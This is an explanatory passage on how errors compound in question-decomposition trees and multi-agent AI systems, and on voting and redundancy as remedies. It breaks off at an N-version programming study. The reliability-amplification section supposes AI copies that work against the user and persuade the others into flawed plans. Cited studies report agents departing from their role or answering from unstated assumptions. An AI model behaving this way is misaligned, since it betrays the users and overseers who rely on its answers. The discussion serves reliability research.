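The workers may have trusted each other too quickly, but a group can get stuck on a wrong answer even if everyone in it reasons perfectly. Economists call this an *information cascade*. *Information Cascades in the Laboratory* (Anderson and Holt, 1997) tested it with urns. The experimenters secretly chose one of two urns. Each participant saw a ball drawn from it and then announced a guess about which urn it was. The others heard the guess but didn't see the ball. Everyone who guessed correctly earned money.

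Suppose two thirds of the balls in the red urn are red and two thirds of those in the blue urn are blue. The first two people each see a red ball and say "red". The third sees a blue ball, but can work out from their answers that they both saw red. Two red balls and one blue make the red urn twice as likely as the blue, so the third person says "red" too.

The fourth person knows that the third would have said "red" whatever the ball was, and so learns nothing from that guess. This puts the fourth person, and everyone after, in the same position as the third, so their agreement is based on only the first two balls, however many people follow.

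Now suppose that a person whose ball exactly balances the evidence so far goes by that ball. A cascade then starts as soon as one colour is two balls ahead. For each pair of people, the chance that both see the misleading colour is 1/9, the chance that both see the right one is 4/9, and otherwise the count is level again. The cascade is therefore wrong with probability

(1/9) / (1/9 + 4/9) = 20%.

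Following the others is the right choice for each person, because someone who relied only on their own ball would be wrong a third of the time. But if 15 people showed each other the balls they drew and went with the majority, they would be wrong only 9% of the time, and with more people the error rate would fall towards zero. The cascade's error rate stays at 20% because the people who join it don't reveal their own evidence.

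Anderson and Holt found that cascades formed in most of the cases where it was rational to follow the early guesses. Later experiments gave different results on how often people reason this way. In *Informational Cascades in the Laboratory*, Spiwoks, Bizer and Hein (2005) ran an extended version of the test with 227 people, and fewer than 10% of them drew the correct conclusions from other people's guesses and the odds.

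A cascade can start in a decomposition tree when several people answer the same question in turn and each sees the earlier answers, or when a second helper sees the first one's conclusion but not the evidence for it. A helper who reports their findings before hearing others' views gives the node above new information, even if their best guess after hearing those views would have been to agree.

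## Bad splits and wrong leaf answers

A node can reach a wrong answer even when all its subanswers are correct, because they may not settle the question. The family that forgot to ask about tax, insurance and repairs needed a better split. The other family's helper misread the lease, so that family needed a more careful helper.

### How a split fails

The damage from a missing subquestion depends on the combining rule. Leaving out the question about the landlord removes a requirement, so the answer about home charging can only err towards "yes". The answer about the winter drive can only err towards "no" if nobody asks about chargers on the way. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (Shekkizhar, Jwalapuram et al., 2026) studied more than 2,500 runs in which AI agents acting for different people or organisations had to work together. In one legal case, the lead agent listed an expert's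 report as "not provided", although another agent had it and the lead had never asked for it.

**Subanswers can all be true without implying the answer above them.** The family's split for the winter drive has this gap. Its subanswers are that the drive is 260 km, the range is 240 km and there is a working fast charger on the way. If the charger is 250 km from home, the car stops 10 km short of it, so the "yes" is false even though all three subanswers are true. Asking where the charger is would close the gap, but the gap is hard to see because the list already includes distance, range and a charger.

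**Context lost in the brief.** The cost comparison should use €9,000, the price of the electric car minus what the old car sells for. If the helper is asked only what the electric car costs, it correctly reports €12,000, and the comparison wrongly shows that the savings of €10,500 don't cover the cost. In the runs that Shekkizhar and colleagues studied, agents that delegated a task often dropped or changed its conditions, such as a price ceiling or a required approval.

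**A subquestion nobody can answer.** The fuel saving depends on what petrol will cost in four years, and a helper who gets that question can only guess or leave it blank. Some questions are answerable but go to the wrong person. Shekkizhar and colleagues saw agents ask others to analyse files that only the asker had. Some replied that they didn't have the files, while others answered from assumptions without mentioning the problem. (Somebody could also put an unanswerable question into a tree on purpose, to hide a flaw.)

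All four are local errors at the node that made the split. The helper who reported €12,000 made no mistake.

### The substitution test

A tester can find the source of a wrong answer by using a *reference split*, which is known to settle the question, and the correct answers to its subquestions. The tester first replaces the system's split with the reference split and lets the same helpers answer. If the root answer is still wrong, the tester replaces the helpers' answers with the correct ones. If the root answer is still wrong after that, the fault is in how the answers are combined.

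| Mistake in the car tree | Original result | Reference split, helpers' answers | Reference split, correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody asked about tax, insurance and repairs | Don't buy | Buy | Buy |
| A helper misread the lease | Don't buy | Don't buy | Buy |
| Someone overlooked the charger when combining | Don't buy | Don't buy | Don't buy |

Run over many questions, the test measures how much each kind of mistake lowers accuracy. If accuracy is 50% originally, 60% with reference splits, and 85% with correct leaf answers as well, then bad splits account for 10 points of the loss, wrong leaf answers for 25, and mistakes in combining for the remaining 15. Xu and colleagues' three ratios divide up the loss in much the same way.

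The test can mislead in two ways. First, the new subquestions may be easier as well as more complete, so a gain from the reference split doesn't prove that the old split had a gap. For example, a helper asked whether the lease mentions *car* chargers might not have misread the clause about satellite dishes. Second, if the family both forgot the insurance and misread the lease, the reference split alone changes nothing, so the error appears to come only from the leaf and the bad split goes undetected.

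### Results on multi-hop questions

Researchers have run parts of this test on multi-hop questions, which need several facts in sequence. For example, to find out when the 44th US president was born, you first need to know who the 44th president was.

Changing only the splitter can make a large difference. *SEARCH-R* (2026) reports that its system's score for overlap with the correct answers was 23.9% higher with a trained splitter than with an untrained language model in its place. This gain is relative, so a score of 40 would become about 50. An older system for questions that require a subtraction had less to gain from better splits. *Discrete Reasoning Templates for Natural Language Understanding* (2021) reports results on par with the best systems of the time for both its own splits and the reference splits, although its own splits picked out all the right phrases only 73% of the time.

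When the splits are good, many of the remaining errors come from wrong subanswers. *When Do Decompositions Help for Machine Reading?* (2022) examined 50 errors from a model given reference splits. In 20 cases an earlier wrong answer carried through, and in 9 the model made its mistake at the last step. The other 21 came from invalid or missing annotations, so they reveal little about the model. *Is a Question Decomposition Unit All We Need?* (2022) also names errors carried over from earlier steps as the main problem. In one common case, the first subquestion had several correct answers and the model omitted the one needed later.

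Ren, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Meet, Compare, or Abstain*, come closest to making both substitutions, though in their company's unusual system. A language model extracts facts from documents in advance. For each question, a planner (also a language model) writes a chain of lookups, which ordinary software carries out. The system answered only 17% of questions correctly on HotpotQA, a standard multi-hop test. Ren and colleagues blame the planner for 9.4% of the broken chains they examined. In the rest, the stored facts didn't include the final answer. On a harder test, FRAMES, they estimate that perfect plans would raise the system's score from 2.6% to at most 4.9%.

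Correcting a leaf answer often didn't correct the final answer. When Ren and colleagues inserted the right answer to the second lookup by hand, 11 of 13 questions still failed, which they attributed to problems elsewhere in the chain. They also repaired the fact extraction for 1,509 questions whose chains had failed at the first lookup. That lookup then worked for 79% of them, but only 22% of those ended in a correct answer.

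Wrong leaf answers did more harm than bad splits in most of these studies, but multi-hop questions are easy to split. The wording of "When was the 44th US president born?" makes the two subquestions almost obvious. It is harder to see from "Should we buy this car?" that a subquestion about the landlord might matter.

The cause of an error is harder to identify without substitution. In *Rethinking Decomposition*, Liao, Gill and colleagues (2026) had models turn questions about a database of US bridges into database queries. People checked the subquestions for 82 questions. They judged 250 of the 258 subquestions valid, and 76 of the questions had only valid subquestions. Yet GPT-4o, now an old model, got 86 of 100 questions right when told to split by default and 90 when it answered directly. Liao and colleagues suspect that the steps after splitting caused the lower score. That is plausible,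 but a set of valid subquestions can still be incomplete, as the family's questions about price, fuel and warranty were.

### The same subtasks with different workers

Santos (2026), in *Right-Sizing LLM-Agent Decomposition in VAT Determination*, kept the subtasks fixed and changed only which AI agents did them. The agents worked out the value-added tax on 40 invented sales, five times each, in five steps: classify the goods or services, decide which country's tax applies (the jurisdiction), look up the rate, check for exemptions, and determine whether the seller or the buyer owes the tax, and how much. Either a single agent did all five steps, or a coordinating program assigned them to one, two, three or five workers.

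| Arrangement | Failing runs out of 200 | First error at jurisdiction | First error at rate | First error at final step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 49 | 30 | 0 | 19 |
| One worker | 56 | 23 | 0 | 33 |
| Two workers | 34 | 0 | 15 | 19 |
| Three workers | 34 | 7 | 10 | 17 |
| Five workers | 46 | 6 | 1 | 39 |

The single agent first went wrong at the jurisdiction step in 30 of its 49 failures. With five workers, 39 of 46 failures began at the final step, where a worker had to reconcile records that others had produced. Part of this shift came from adding the coordinating program, since even a single worker under that program first failed at the final step in 33 of 56 cases.

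The table can also partly stand in for a substitution test. If the first error is at the final step, all the earlier answers were correct. Perfect answers to the first four steps could therefore have prevented at most 7 of the 46 failures with five workers, compared with at most 30 of the single agent's 49.

Setups with two or three workers had the fewest failures, but the experiment is too small to establish that a moderate number of workers is best. Their lead of six percentage points over setups with five workers could be chance, and none of the four main comparisons was significant after correction for multiple tests. Santos also used only one fairly cheap model.

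An early version of the experiment had a real case of context lost in the brief. The worker on the final step needed the invoice amounts to calculate the tax, but the brief left them out, so the worker received them only if an earlier worker happened to copy them. With two workers, the cases that needed an amount failed every time. Santos corrected the brief and reran the main experiment.

Besides substituting correct answers, Santos tried replacing one record with a wrong one in the right format. Accuracy fell by 20 points for the single agent, 32 for one worker and 46 to 49 for two or more. The single agent had an advantage because Santos changed its record only after it had completed all the steps. Comparing one worker with several is fairer, and suggests that dividing the work made a wrong subanswer more harmful.

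### Failures in teams of agents

*Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025) presents a broader catalogue, built from records of seven systems in which several AI agents work together. It lists 14 kinds of failure in three groups, and the latest version covers 1,642 runs.

| Group | Share of all failures found | Share of runs with at least one |
|---|---|---|
| System design (earlier "specification"), e.g. an agent departs from its task or role | about 44% | 58% |
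| Misalignment between agents, e.g. one ignores another's input | about 32% | 53% |
| Verification, i.e. missing or faulty checks | about 24% | 55% |

The last column comes from He, who used the same records to estimate how often a brief goes wrong. Three quarters of the runs had at least one failure.

The catalogue suggests that much of what goes wrong in such teams lies in how the work is divided, handed over and checked, which better leaf answers would not fix. But the 44% is not the share of bad splits, because an agent that departs from its task may have had a good brief. The catalogue also has no group for agents that understood their task but got the answer wrong.

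### Is finding a good split the hard part?

In a deliberately one-sided 2022 essay, the alignment researcher John Wentworth argued that people can't split most hard intellectual problems well, and that trees built from imitations of people will have the same weakness. His main evidence is that coordination fails in companies, even though they have strong reasons to divide such work well and most employees are honestly trying to help. He thinks a business owner who knows what a contract should achieve and a lawyer who knows the law will usually write a worse contract together than one person who knows both. Wentworth accepts that production lines and competitive markets divide work well. But a tree has to split every hard subproblem, and a single one that can't be split well can spoil the final answer.

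An engineer who agreed with him explained the difficulty using the example of a hardware project, where the best solution to a problem with a laser may be to change the algorithm, or to notice that the customer needs something slightly different. A helper who sees only the laser branch won't find either solution. In a simpler version of the problem, which Ren and colleagues ran into, a planner can't determine which facts are available about a person until an earlier lookup has identified that person.

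Wentworth also cited an experiment by Ought in which people solved programming puzzles in relay, each working for a few minutes before handing over their notes. By one participant's account, people mostly repeated each other's work until somebody ignored the notes and solved the puzzle alone. Another participant, commenting on *Solving Math Problems by Relay*, compared the experience to returning to one's own work after a break without having written down what to do next. But nobody in a relay has to choose subquestions, so the experiment is better evidence about lost context than about splitting. Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, had predicted the poor result because he thought the turns were too short for people to explain anything.

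Shah mainly replied that copies of an AI system, unlike employees, share an aim, and that a good method for dividing work has to be developed only once before every copy can use it. Shah also argued that a very large tree could try far more approaches than any company. Wentworth agreed that methods could be reused, but thought that if so much depended on this, researchers should already be testing it with people. Others suggested that most of the tree could work on organising the rest. Wentworth answered that designing such an organisation may be as hard as the original problem.

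It is feasible to search for a good split if somebody can recognise one. If each attempt has a 30% chance of being sound, five independent attempts will include at least one sound split 83% of the time. To collect training examples, *Text Modular Networks* (2020) generated five candidates for each next subquestion and kept the chains that produced the expected answers. It then counted subquestion words that didn't come from the question or earlier answers, words of the question that no subquestion covered, and answers that no later step used. In the car tree, a count of unused answers would flag the question about the warranty. None of the counts would reveal the missing question about insurance, because "Would the electric car cost less over five years?" doesn't mention insurance.

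*Exploring Question Decomposition for Zero-Shot VQA* (2023), a study of questions about images, counts a split as good if it leads the model to the correct answer, and doesn't otherwise define a good split. This test works for training on questions with known answers, but not for a family that needs to know now whether its split is sound.

Another precaution is to ask more subquestions than necessary. *Question Decomposition for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) allowed a model up to five subquestions per question. On HotpotQA it wrote exactly five 98.6% of the time, although two facts were enough for about two thirds of the questions. The researchers wanted this surplus to make it less likely that a search would miss something. Extra subquestions do little harm when they only bring in more documents. But if a car is accepted only when every subanswer is "yes", each extra subquestion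 adds another chance of wrongly rejecting a good car.

The successes so far are mostly on questions with known answers and fairly obvious parts. They show that models can learn to split such questions better, which Wentworth's argument doesn't rule out. These studies don't test whether models can also learn to split open-ended problems better.

### Why repeating leaf answers can't mend a bad split

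If the family forgets about tax, insurance and repairs, the answer will wrongly be "no" even if a hundred helpers confirm that the price is €9,000 and the fuel saving is €7,500. A single careless helper who reported a price of €7,000 would have produced the right answer, "yes", by accident. Asking more helpers removes that lucky error and makes the wrong answer look more certain.

Suppose a split into three parts is sound 80% of the time, a bad split always gives a wrong answer, and all three leaves must be right. If each leaf is right 90% of the time, root accuracy is

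0.8 × 0.9³ = 58%.

With three independent answers per leaf and a majority vote, each leaf is right 97.2% of the time and root accuracy rises to 73%. More answers per leaf can bring root accuracy closer to 80% but never above it.

The ceiling drops as trees grow, because every node above the leaves needs a split. The car tree has 4 splits, a full three-way tree with one more level has 13, and one with two more has 40. If each split is sound 95% of the time and any bad split spoils the result, the root answers of these trees will be right 81%, 51% and 13% of the time, even with perfect leaf answers and perfect combining. Raising the ceiling requires better splits, for instance by having several people split the same question independently and looking for subquestions that only some of them included.

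## Answering each question several times and voting

The product formula assumes a single attempt at each piece of work. The family could instead ask three helpers to read the lease and go with the majority. Answering the same node several times and comparing the results is called *redundancy*. Under the right conditions, it prevents almost all compounding with a modest amount of extra work.

### Three copies and a majority

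Suppose three helpers answer a yes-or-no question independently, each wrong with probability e. The majority is wrong if exactly two of them are wrong, which has probability 3e²(1 − e), or if all three are, which has probability e³. Together that gives the earlier formula for majority rule,

3e² − 2e³,

or roughly 3e² when e is small. An error rate of 5% falls to 0.7%, and one of 1% falls to 0.03%. If three people do the work at every node of the car tree, the chance of a flawless tree rises from 51% to 91%. For a tree of 364 nodes with 99% accuracy per node, it rises from 2.6% to 90%.

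Voting works well on errors that are rare, so it has to happen on each question, before errors accumulate. Suppose the family instead used the same 39 pieces of work to run the whole tree three times and took the majority of the three final answers. If any mistake spoils a run, each run is wrong 49% of the time, and the majority is still wrong 48% of the time.

With more copies, the error rate falls faster still. A majority vote among an odd number n of copies is wrong only if at least (n + 1)/2 of them are wrong. If each copy has a 5% error rate, a vote of five is wrong about 0.12% of the time and a vote of thirteen about once in a million. All these figures assume that copies err independently, and voting helps much less when they share mistakes.

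### When the voter also makes mistakes

In a circuit, the part that takes the vote is as unreliable as any other. John von Neumann (1952), in *Probabilistic Logics and the Synthesis of Reliable Organisms from Unreliable Components*, therefore let every part fail. The earlier formula for a combining step that slips then gives the error rate after a vote, with a for the error rate of the inputs and ε for that of the voter:

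ε + (1 − 2ε)(3a² − 2a³).

To see when this helps, take inputs that are only slightly better than coin tosses. A perfect three-way vote makes their small advantage over a coin toss 1.5 times as large, because 1.5 is the slope of 3a² − 2a³ at one half. The voter's own mistakes then shrink the advantage by a factor of 1 − 2ε. The vote therefore gains ground only if

1.5 × (1 − 2ε) > 1, which means ε < 1/6.

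If ε is 1/6 or more, the result of a vote is less reliable than its inputs, unless the inputs are already no better than coin tosses. If ε is below 1/6, repeated voting brings the error rate to a stable level somewhat above ε.

| Voter's error rate | Error rate after many rounds of voting |
|---|---|
| 1% | 1.03% |
| 5% | 5.9% |
| 10% | 14.6% |
| 15% | 31% |
| 16.7% | 50% |

Von Neumann showed that alternating levels that compute with levels that vote works if each part fails less than 0.73% of the time (recounted in Evans and Schulman, 2003, *On the Maximum Tolerable Noise of k-Input Gates for Reliable Computation*). In 1991 Hajek and Weller proved that the exact limit on the failure rate is 1/6 for tree-shaped circuits whose parts have three inputs. Below that rate, such a circuit can compute any yes-or-no function with some fixed advantage over a coin toss, and at 1/6 or above this is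 impossible. Evans and Schulman extended the result to every odd number of inputs, and their formula gives a limit of about 23% for five inputs and 27% for seven.

Redundancy matters most when a value passes through many steps. Leverentz and Thomas (2018), in lecture slides on von Neumann's work, describe a part that stores a single yes or no and flips it with a small probability at each step. With a 1% chance of a flip, the stored value is wrong 43% of the time after 100 steps, and the error rate eventually approaches 50%. With a three-way vote at each step, the error rate would stay at about 1% indefinitely. In a pure tree, however, each of the three copies needs three more below it, so 100 levels would take 3¹⁰⁰ copies. Von Neumann avoided this by carrying every value on a bundle of lines, which he shuffled between votes. A decomposition tree made of software can avoid it more simply,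 because an ordinary program can count the votes practically without error and pass up a single winner.

A large computation needs the most copies when it computes parity, where every input matters. Suppose a circuit reads each of n inputs m times, and each reading is wrong with probability δ. All the readings of a given input are wrong with probability δᵐ, so about n × δᵐ inputs cannot be recovered. Keeping that number small requires m to grow with the logarithm of n. *On a Lower Bound for the Redundancy of Reliable Networks* (Pippenger, Stamoulis and Tsitsiklis, 1991) uses this idea to prove that a reliable circuit for parity must be larger than an error-free one by a factor that grows with the logarithm of its size. (An earlier proof by Dobrushin and Ortyukov seems to have had gaps.) A factor of that order is enough for every function, and a constant factor is enough for many. The logarithmic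 factor grows slowly, only doubling when a circuit goes from a thousand parts to a million.

### Reliability amplification

In 2016, Paul Christiano warned about combining slightly fallible decisions and proposed a remedy, *reliability amplification*. His scheme uses three copies of a component, each of which has some small probability ε of working against the user. The copies discuss a decision, and each proposes an action. Each copy then marks every proposal it approves of, and the group takes the one with the most approvals, breaking ties at random.

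At least two of the copies are bad with probability of about 3ε², which is negligible if ε is small. Exactly one is bad with probability of about 3ε. If the group then adopts the bad proposal with probability q, the chance of failure is roughly

3qε + 3ε².

A group that picks blindly has a q of 1/3 and gains nothing. If the two good copies always recognise each other's proposals as good, q is 0 and only 3ε² remains. The scheme therefore depends on how well good copies can tell a good proposal from a bad one.

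Voting also has to remove more errors than combining adds. Suppose each round of amplification combines ten decisions, which raises the failure rate from ε to about 10ε, and then takes a vote, which turns a failure rate of p into about 3p². The whole round turns ε into about 300ε², which is an improvement only if ε is below 1 in 300. From 0.1%, the failure rate falls to 0.03% after one round and 0.003% after two. From 1%, it rises to 2.6% and then 13%.

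If a vote only divides the failure rate by three, one vote per round is never enough, whatever the starting point. More votes per round can be enough, but copies that spend time arguing have less time for the question, so each vote reduces the group's ability somewhat. Christiano's condition was that a round of amplification must add more ability than the group loses through the votes needed to restore its reliability. He thought this was plausible but far from certain.

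He also assumed that the copies are about equally capable. A bad copy much cleverer than the others could talk them into a plan whose flaw they can't see. Theories of redundancy tend to leave this problem out. For example, *On the Reliability of Networks of AI Agents* (2026) excludes debates between models from its main theory because the models' messages can be persuasive and confidently wrong.

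### Good answers that split the vote

Ordinary redundancy relies on all the sound copies giving the same right answer. In an example from Christiano, a question has 99 good answers and one bad one, and each copy picks at random. Voting can't bring the error rate below 1% unless the copies with good answers can agree on one.

Voting can even do harm here. Suppose the family asks helpers to name a working fast charger on the way to the grandparents. There are twelve, and 7% of helpers name each of them. The other 16% name a prominent charger that is out of order. A single helper is right 84% of the time. But if the family asks a hundred helpers and takes the charger with the most votes, it will usually drive to the broken one, which gets 16 votes on average while each working charger gets 7.

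One remedy is to reword the question until it has one right answer, such as the first working charger after the 150 km mark. Another is Christiano's approval voting, in which each helper marks every listed charger that they believe works. *Decision Protocols in Multi-Agent Large Language Model Conversations* (2026) describes software that offers approval voting, along with ranking the answers and dividing 25 points among them. Approval voting helps only if the helpers can judge chargers that they didn't name.

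A third remedy is to vote on the verdict and ignore the reasons for it. *Certifiable Semantic Agreement Among LLM Agents* (2026) uses this as a fallback. Its method first looks for enough agents that give the same verdict and explanations close in meaning. In an example with ten agents, up to two of them faulty, five are enough. If the explanations differ too much, the method accepts the leading verdict, provided that at least five agents support it and it leads by at least one vote. A one-vote lead worked in tests, but a guarantee against two faulty agents would require a lead of more than two votes. Many nodes in a decomposition tree use only the verdicts from the nodes below them, so they often lose nothing when the explanations are ignored.

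Voting is harder with a series of decisions. Three good copies may have three different plans, each with a different first step. Once the group has chosen one step, only the copy that proposed it knows how to continue, so the group depends on that copy alone. Christiano concluded that the copies would have to work out a shared plan that any of them could continue.

### A million steps without an error

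Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, showed that redundancy can keep a very long task free of errors when each step has one right answer. Their system, MAKER, played the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks from one of three pegs to another, one disk at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. Moving D disks takes at least 2ᴰ − 1 moves, or 1,048,575 for 20 disks. Each move starts from the position left by the last, so a single error spoils the whole solution. Language models that tried to write out the whole solution had managed five or six disks before their success rate dropped to zero.

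MAKER calls the model separately for every move. Each prompt contains the strategy, the previous move and the current position, and the model returns the next move and the new position. A program repeats the call until one answer has k more votes than any other, a rule called *first-to-ahead-by-k*.

Suppose an answer is right with probability p, and all the wrong answers are identical, which is the worst case. Any series of votes that the right answer wins contains exactly k more right votes than wrong ones. Swapping right and wrong throughout gives a series that the wrong answer wins, and its probability is lower by a factor of ((1 − p)/p)ᵏ. Since this is true of every such series, the right answer wins with probability

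1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)ᵏ).

The table applies this to the 20-disk puzzle with an error rate of 1 in 1,000 per answer.

| Lead required (k) | Chance of a wrong move at each step | Expected wrong moves | Chance of a flawless run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no voting) | 1 in 1,000 | 1,049 | less than 1 in 10⁴⁵⁵ |
| 2 | 1 in a million | 1.05 | 35% |
| 3 | 1 in a billion | 0.001 | 99.9% |

When an answer must lead by three votes to win, most steps need only three answers, so the error-free run uses about three times as many answers as a run with one answer per step, which would almost certainly fail. With a required lead of four, a run of a billion steps would have the same chance of finishing without an error. The required lead grows with the logarithm of the number of steps s, and the total number of answers grows in proportion to s × ln s.

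The cost grows much faster with the number of steps per call. If each call covers m steps, two answers match only if all m steps match, which multiplies the expected cost by 1/pᵐ⁻¹. At 99.9% accuracy per step, ten steps per call add only about 1% to the cost, but 1,000 steps make it 2.7 times as high and 10,000 steps about 22,000 times. The formula alone therefore gives little reason to prefer one step per call to ten. The better argument for one step is that models become less accurate as their context fills up, which the formula leaves out by keeping p constant.

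MAKER also discards suspicious answers before the vote. Meyerson and colleagues threw out any answer longer than 750 tokens or in the wrong format. Answers longer than about 700 tokens were wrong roughly 10% of the time, compared with about 1 in 1,000 for shorter ones. In one long answer, the model tried to move a disk that had another on top of it. It then found three legal moves where the strategy should have left only one, and repeated the same reasoning until it reached the limit. Such answers were too rare to affect the average error rate much, but discarding suspicious answers removed many of the cases where the first two answers at a step were both wrong. Without the filter, these cases were far more common than they would be if errors were independent.

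For the full run they chose gpt-4.1-mini, a small model that doesn't reason before answering, because their formula predicted the lowest cost for it among the commercial models. In two trial runs on the same 10,000 steps, it never got the same step wrong twice. With k set to 3, it completed all 1,048,575 moves without an error. Step 10,241 took 18 votes because some samples read the list of disks on one peg from the wrong end. When the researchers drew more samples after the vote, the right answer kept pulling ahead.

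This is strong evidence against the idea that small error rates must ruin long computations, but the result depended on several conditions. The researchers supplied the strategy and split the task into single moves. Each step had one right answer, so a program could compare answers for an exact match. At every step, the right answer was more likely than any wrong one. Meyerson and colleagues acknowledge that a few lines of ordinary code could solve the puzzle, but they wanted to test whether models can carry out instructions reliably, not whether they can find a strategy.

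### When the wrong answer is the favourite

Voting amplifies the most common answer, even when it is wrong. If a model gets a yes-or-no question right 40% of the time, the formula gives the right answer a 23% chance of winning when k is 3 and a 1.7% chance when k is 10. With more than two possible answers, the right one doesn't need a majority. It can win with 35% of the votes if no wrong answer gets more than 20%, but it will lose with 45% if one wrong answer gets 50%.

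In *LEAD*, Pushkin and Abbé (2026) found such steps in another puzzle, Checkers Jumping. Red and blue checkers start at opposite ends of a strip and must swap places by sliding and jumping. As with MAKER, the model had the strategy and made one move per call. The table gives the share of runs that the model o4-mini completed.

| Checkers per side | Moves | No voting | First to lead by 3 | LEAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
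| 11 | 143 | 14% | 76% | 100% |
| 12 | 168 | 0% | 16% | 56% |
| 13 | 195 | 0% | 0% | 76% |

The voting rule that had let a smaller model complete a million moves of one puzzle failed within 195 moves of another. The length of the task was not the cause, since GPT-5.2, a stronger model, completed every run with voting at 14 checkers per side and none at 15, but 96% at 16. Most steps had almost no errors, but at 15 per side GPT-5.2 got some steps wrong more than half the time, and one such step is enough to stop nearly every run.

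The hard steps mostly involved long rows of identical checkers. When a move added a red checker to a row of reds, o4-mini tended to write down one too few. In the Towers of Hanoi every disk has its own number, which makes a position easier to copy correctly. Pushkin and Abbé suggest numbering the checkers too, though they haven't tested this. Rewriting the question in this way may help more with a hard step than any number of votes.

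Their own method, LEAD, makes the steps larger where it finds disagreement. If the first answers to a step all agree, it accepts that answer. If not, it has the model plan eight moves at a time, starting from the current position and from the one before, and counts the moves these plans give for the disputed step. When the model failed on a hard step alone, it often got the step right as part of a longer plan. At 13 checkers per side, LEAD used nearly five times as many tokens as plain voting. It can still fail if the first answers all agree on a wrong move. To make that less likely in two of the hardest tests, the researchers had to raise the number of first answers to 70.

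### Tasks that nobody has split in advance

Meyerson and colleagues made a first attempt to have models choose the split as well, testing it on multiplication of large numbers. Some agents propose ways to divide a problem into two simpler ones, with a rule for combining the results. Other agents vote on the proposals, and the system splits each half the same way, down to a fixed depth. Agents also vote on the answers and the combined results. Because the voters choose from a list, the proposed splits don't have to match word for word. As the number of votes grew, accuracy rose to 100% on problems with two five-digit numbers and 95% on those with two six-digit numbers. But multiplication is a favorable test, because there are well-known ways to split it and each product has one right answer.

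Patel, Surendira and colleagues (2026) apply this approach to office work, such as processing financial documents and analysing contracts, in *The Six Sigma Agent*. A planner splits the task into small actions, and several different models carry out each one. A program groups the answers by meaning and picks the largest group, asking for more answers if the vote is close. The researchers, who work for the AI vendor Lyzr, report errors falling to 3.4 per million actions, 14,700 times fewer than with a single agent.

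There is reason to be careful with that number, which comes from dividing 5%, the error rate they use in their calculations, by 3.4 in a million, the target that gives the system its name. Confirming that the system meets this target by counting errors would take nearly 900,000 actions without an error. The method still requires each action to have only one correct output, models to get it right more than half the time, and their errors to be independent. The planner therefore has to find a split with these properties, which the Towers of Hanoi had from the start.

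Measured gains can be much smaller than the formulas suggest. In *DIANOIA*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) had models write short programs and other models review each proposal. If the reviewers erred independently, their errors should have shrunk exponentially with the number of reviewers, but going from one reviewer to three only raised accuracy from 84.6% to 85.8% and used about 2.6 times as many tokens.

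Some steps may also be impossible to split. In *Decompose, Don't Expand* (2026), a very small model did about as well as far larger ones on four of five tasks once software handled part of the work. The exception was naming a shape from its description, which the researchers could not break down further. Five small models got between 67% and 89% of these names right, and only the strongest models got them all. (The scores are all multiples of one ninth, so the test may have had very few items.) Voting could raise the small models' scores on shapes they usually name correctly, but would lower them on shapes for which their most common answer is wrong.

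## Shared mistakes as the limit on voting

Suppose the clause about satellite dishes is worded so badly that almost everyone thinks it covers car chargers. If three helpers read the lease, all three will probably report a ban on chargers, and thirty helpers would do no better. They can make the same mistake without talking to each other because they are all reading the same clause.

*Correlation across copies* means that repeated answers to the same question tend to be wrong together. It makes voting less effective, because voting corrects one helper's error only if most helpers get that question right. Correlation across nodes, where errors at different questions in one tree occur together, instead raises the average chance of a flawless tree.

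Copies of a single model can make correlated mistakes even though each answer is a fresh random sample. A model that always answers the same 95% of questions correctly and always gets the other 5% wrong will still be wrong on that 5% after a hundred votes on each question. Few models are that consistent, but with enough votes, the vote will still be wrong on every question where the model's most common answer is wrong.

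### Effective votes and the floor

One measure of the damage is the number of independent votes that would be worth as much as n correlated ones:

effective votes = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ).

The correlation ρ between the errors of two copies is 0 if they err independently and 1 if they are always right or wrong together. Averaging n independent votes divides the variance by n, but correlation makes the variance of the average 1 + (n − 1)ρ times as large. So n correlated votes are equivalent to n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent ones. If ρ is 0.39, nine votes are equivalent to about 2.2 independent votes, and no number of votes is equivalent to more than 1/ρ, or about 2.6.

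The number of effective votes doesn't determine how often the majority is wrong. Suppose each of three copies is wrong on 10% of questions, and any two of them are wrong together on 3%. Then ρ is 0.22 and the three copies count as 2.1 effective votes. If the third copy is wrong whenever the other two are, the majority is wrong on those 3% of questions. If the third copy is always right when the other two are wrong, the three pairs fail on different questions and the majority is wrong on 9%.

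Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, describes shared failures more directly. In one of his models, all copies fail together on a share q of questions and err independently on the rest. If a vote on the rest goes wrong with probability v, the overall error rate of the vote is

q + (1 − q) × v.

More votes can bring v close to zero, but the total stays at or above q. The table shows how a 2% floor affects the car tree if a single answer is wrong 5% of the time and every node must be right.

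| Votes per node | Vote wrong, independent errors | Root accuracy | Vote wrong, floor of 2% | Root accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 51% | 5% | 51% |
| 3 | 0.7% | 91% | 2.3% | 74% |
| 5 | 0.12% | 98.5% | 2.03% | 77% |
| Unlimited | 0% | 100% | 2% | 77% |

Five votes per node provide nearly all the improvement that voting can. The remaining errors still compound, but from a rate of 2% per node instead of 5%, so root accuracy is at most 45% with 40 nodes and 9% with 121. These figures assume that shared failures occur independently across nodes. Depending on how the failures cluster, the limit for the car tree could be anywhere from 74% to 98%.

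A floor doesn't require a separate class of impossible questions. Turkmen, Buyukates and Bastopcu (2026), in *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model*, let difficulty vary smoothly and proved that the error rate of equally correlated models still levels off above zero, at

Φ(Φ⁻¹(e) / √ρ),

where e is the error rate of one model and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With e at 5% and ρ at 0.5, the floor is 1%. (In this formula ρ is the correlation between hidden scores that decide whether each model errs, which is usually higher than the correlation between the errors themselves.) MAKER could finish a million steps because its floor was practically zero: in its trial runs, the model never got the same step wrong twice.

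### Twenty-seven programs from one specification

Software engineers encountered shared mistakes long before language models. In *N-version programming*, proposed in 1978, several programmers independently write the same program, and a computer runs all the versions and uses the majority output. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether such programs fail independently.

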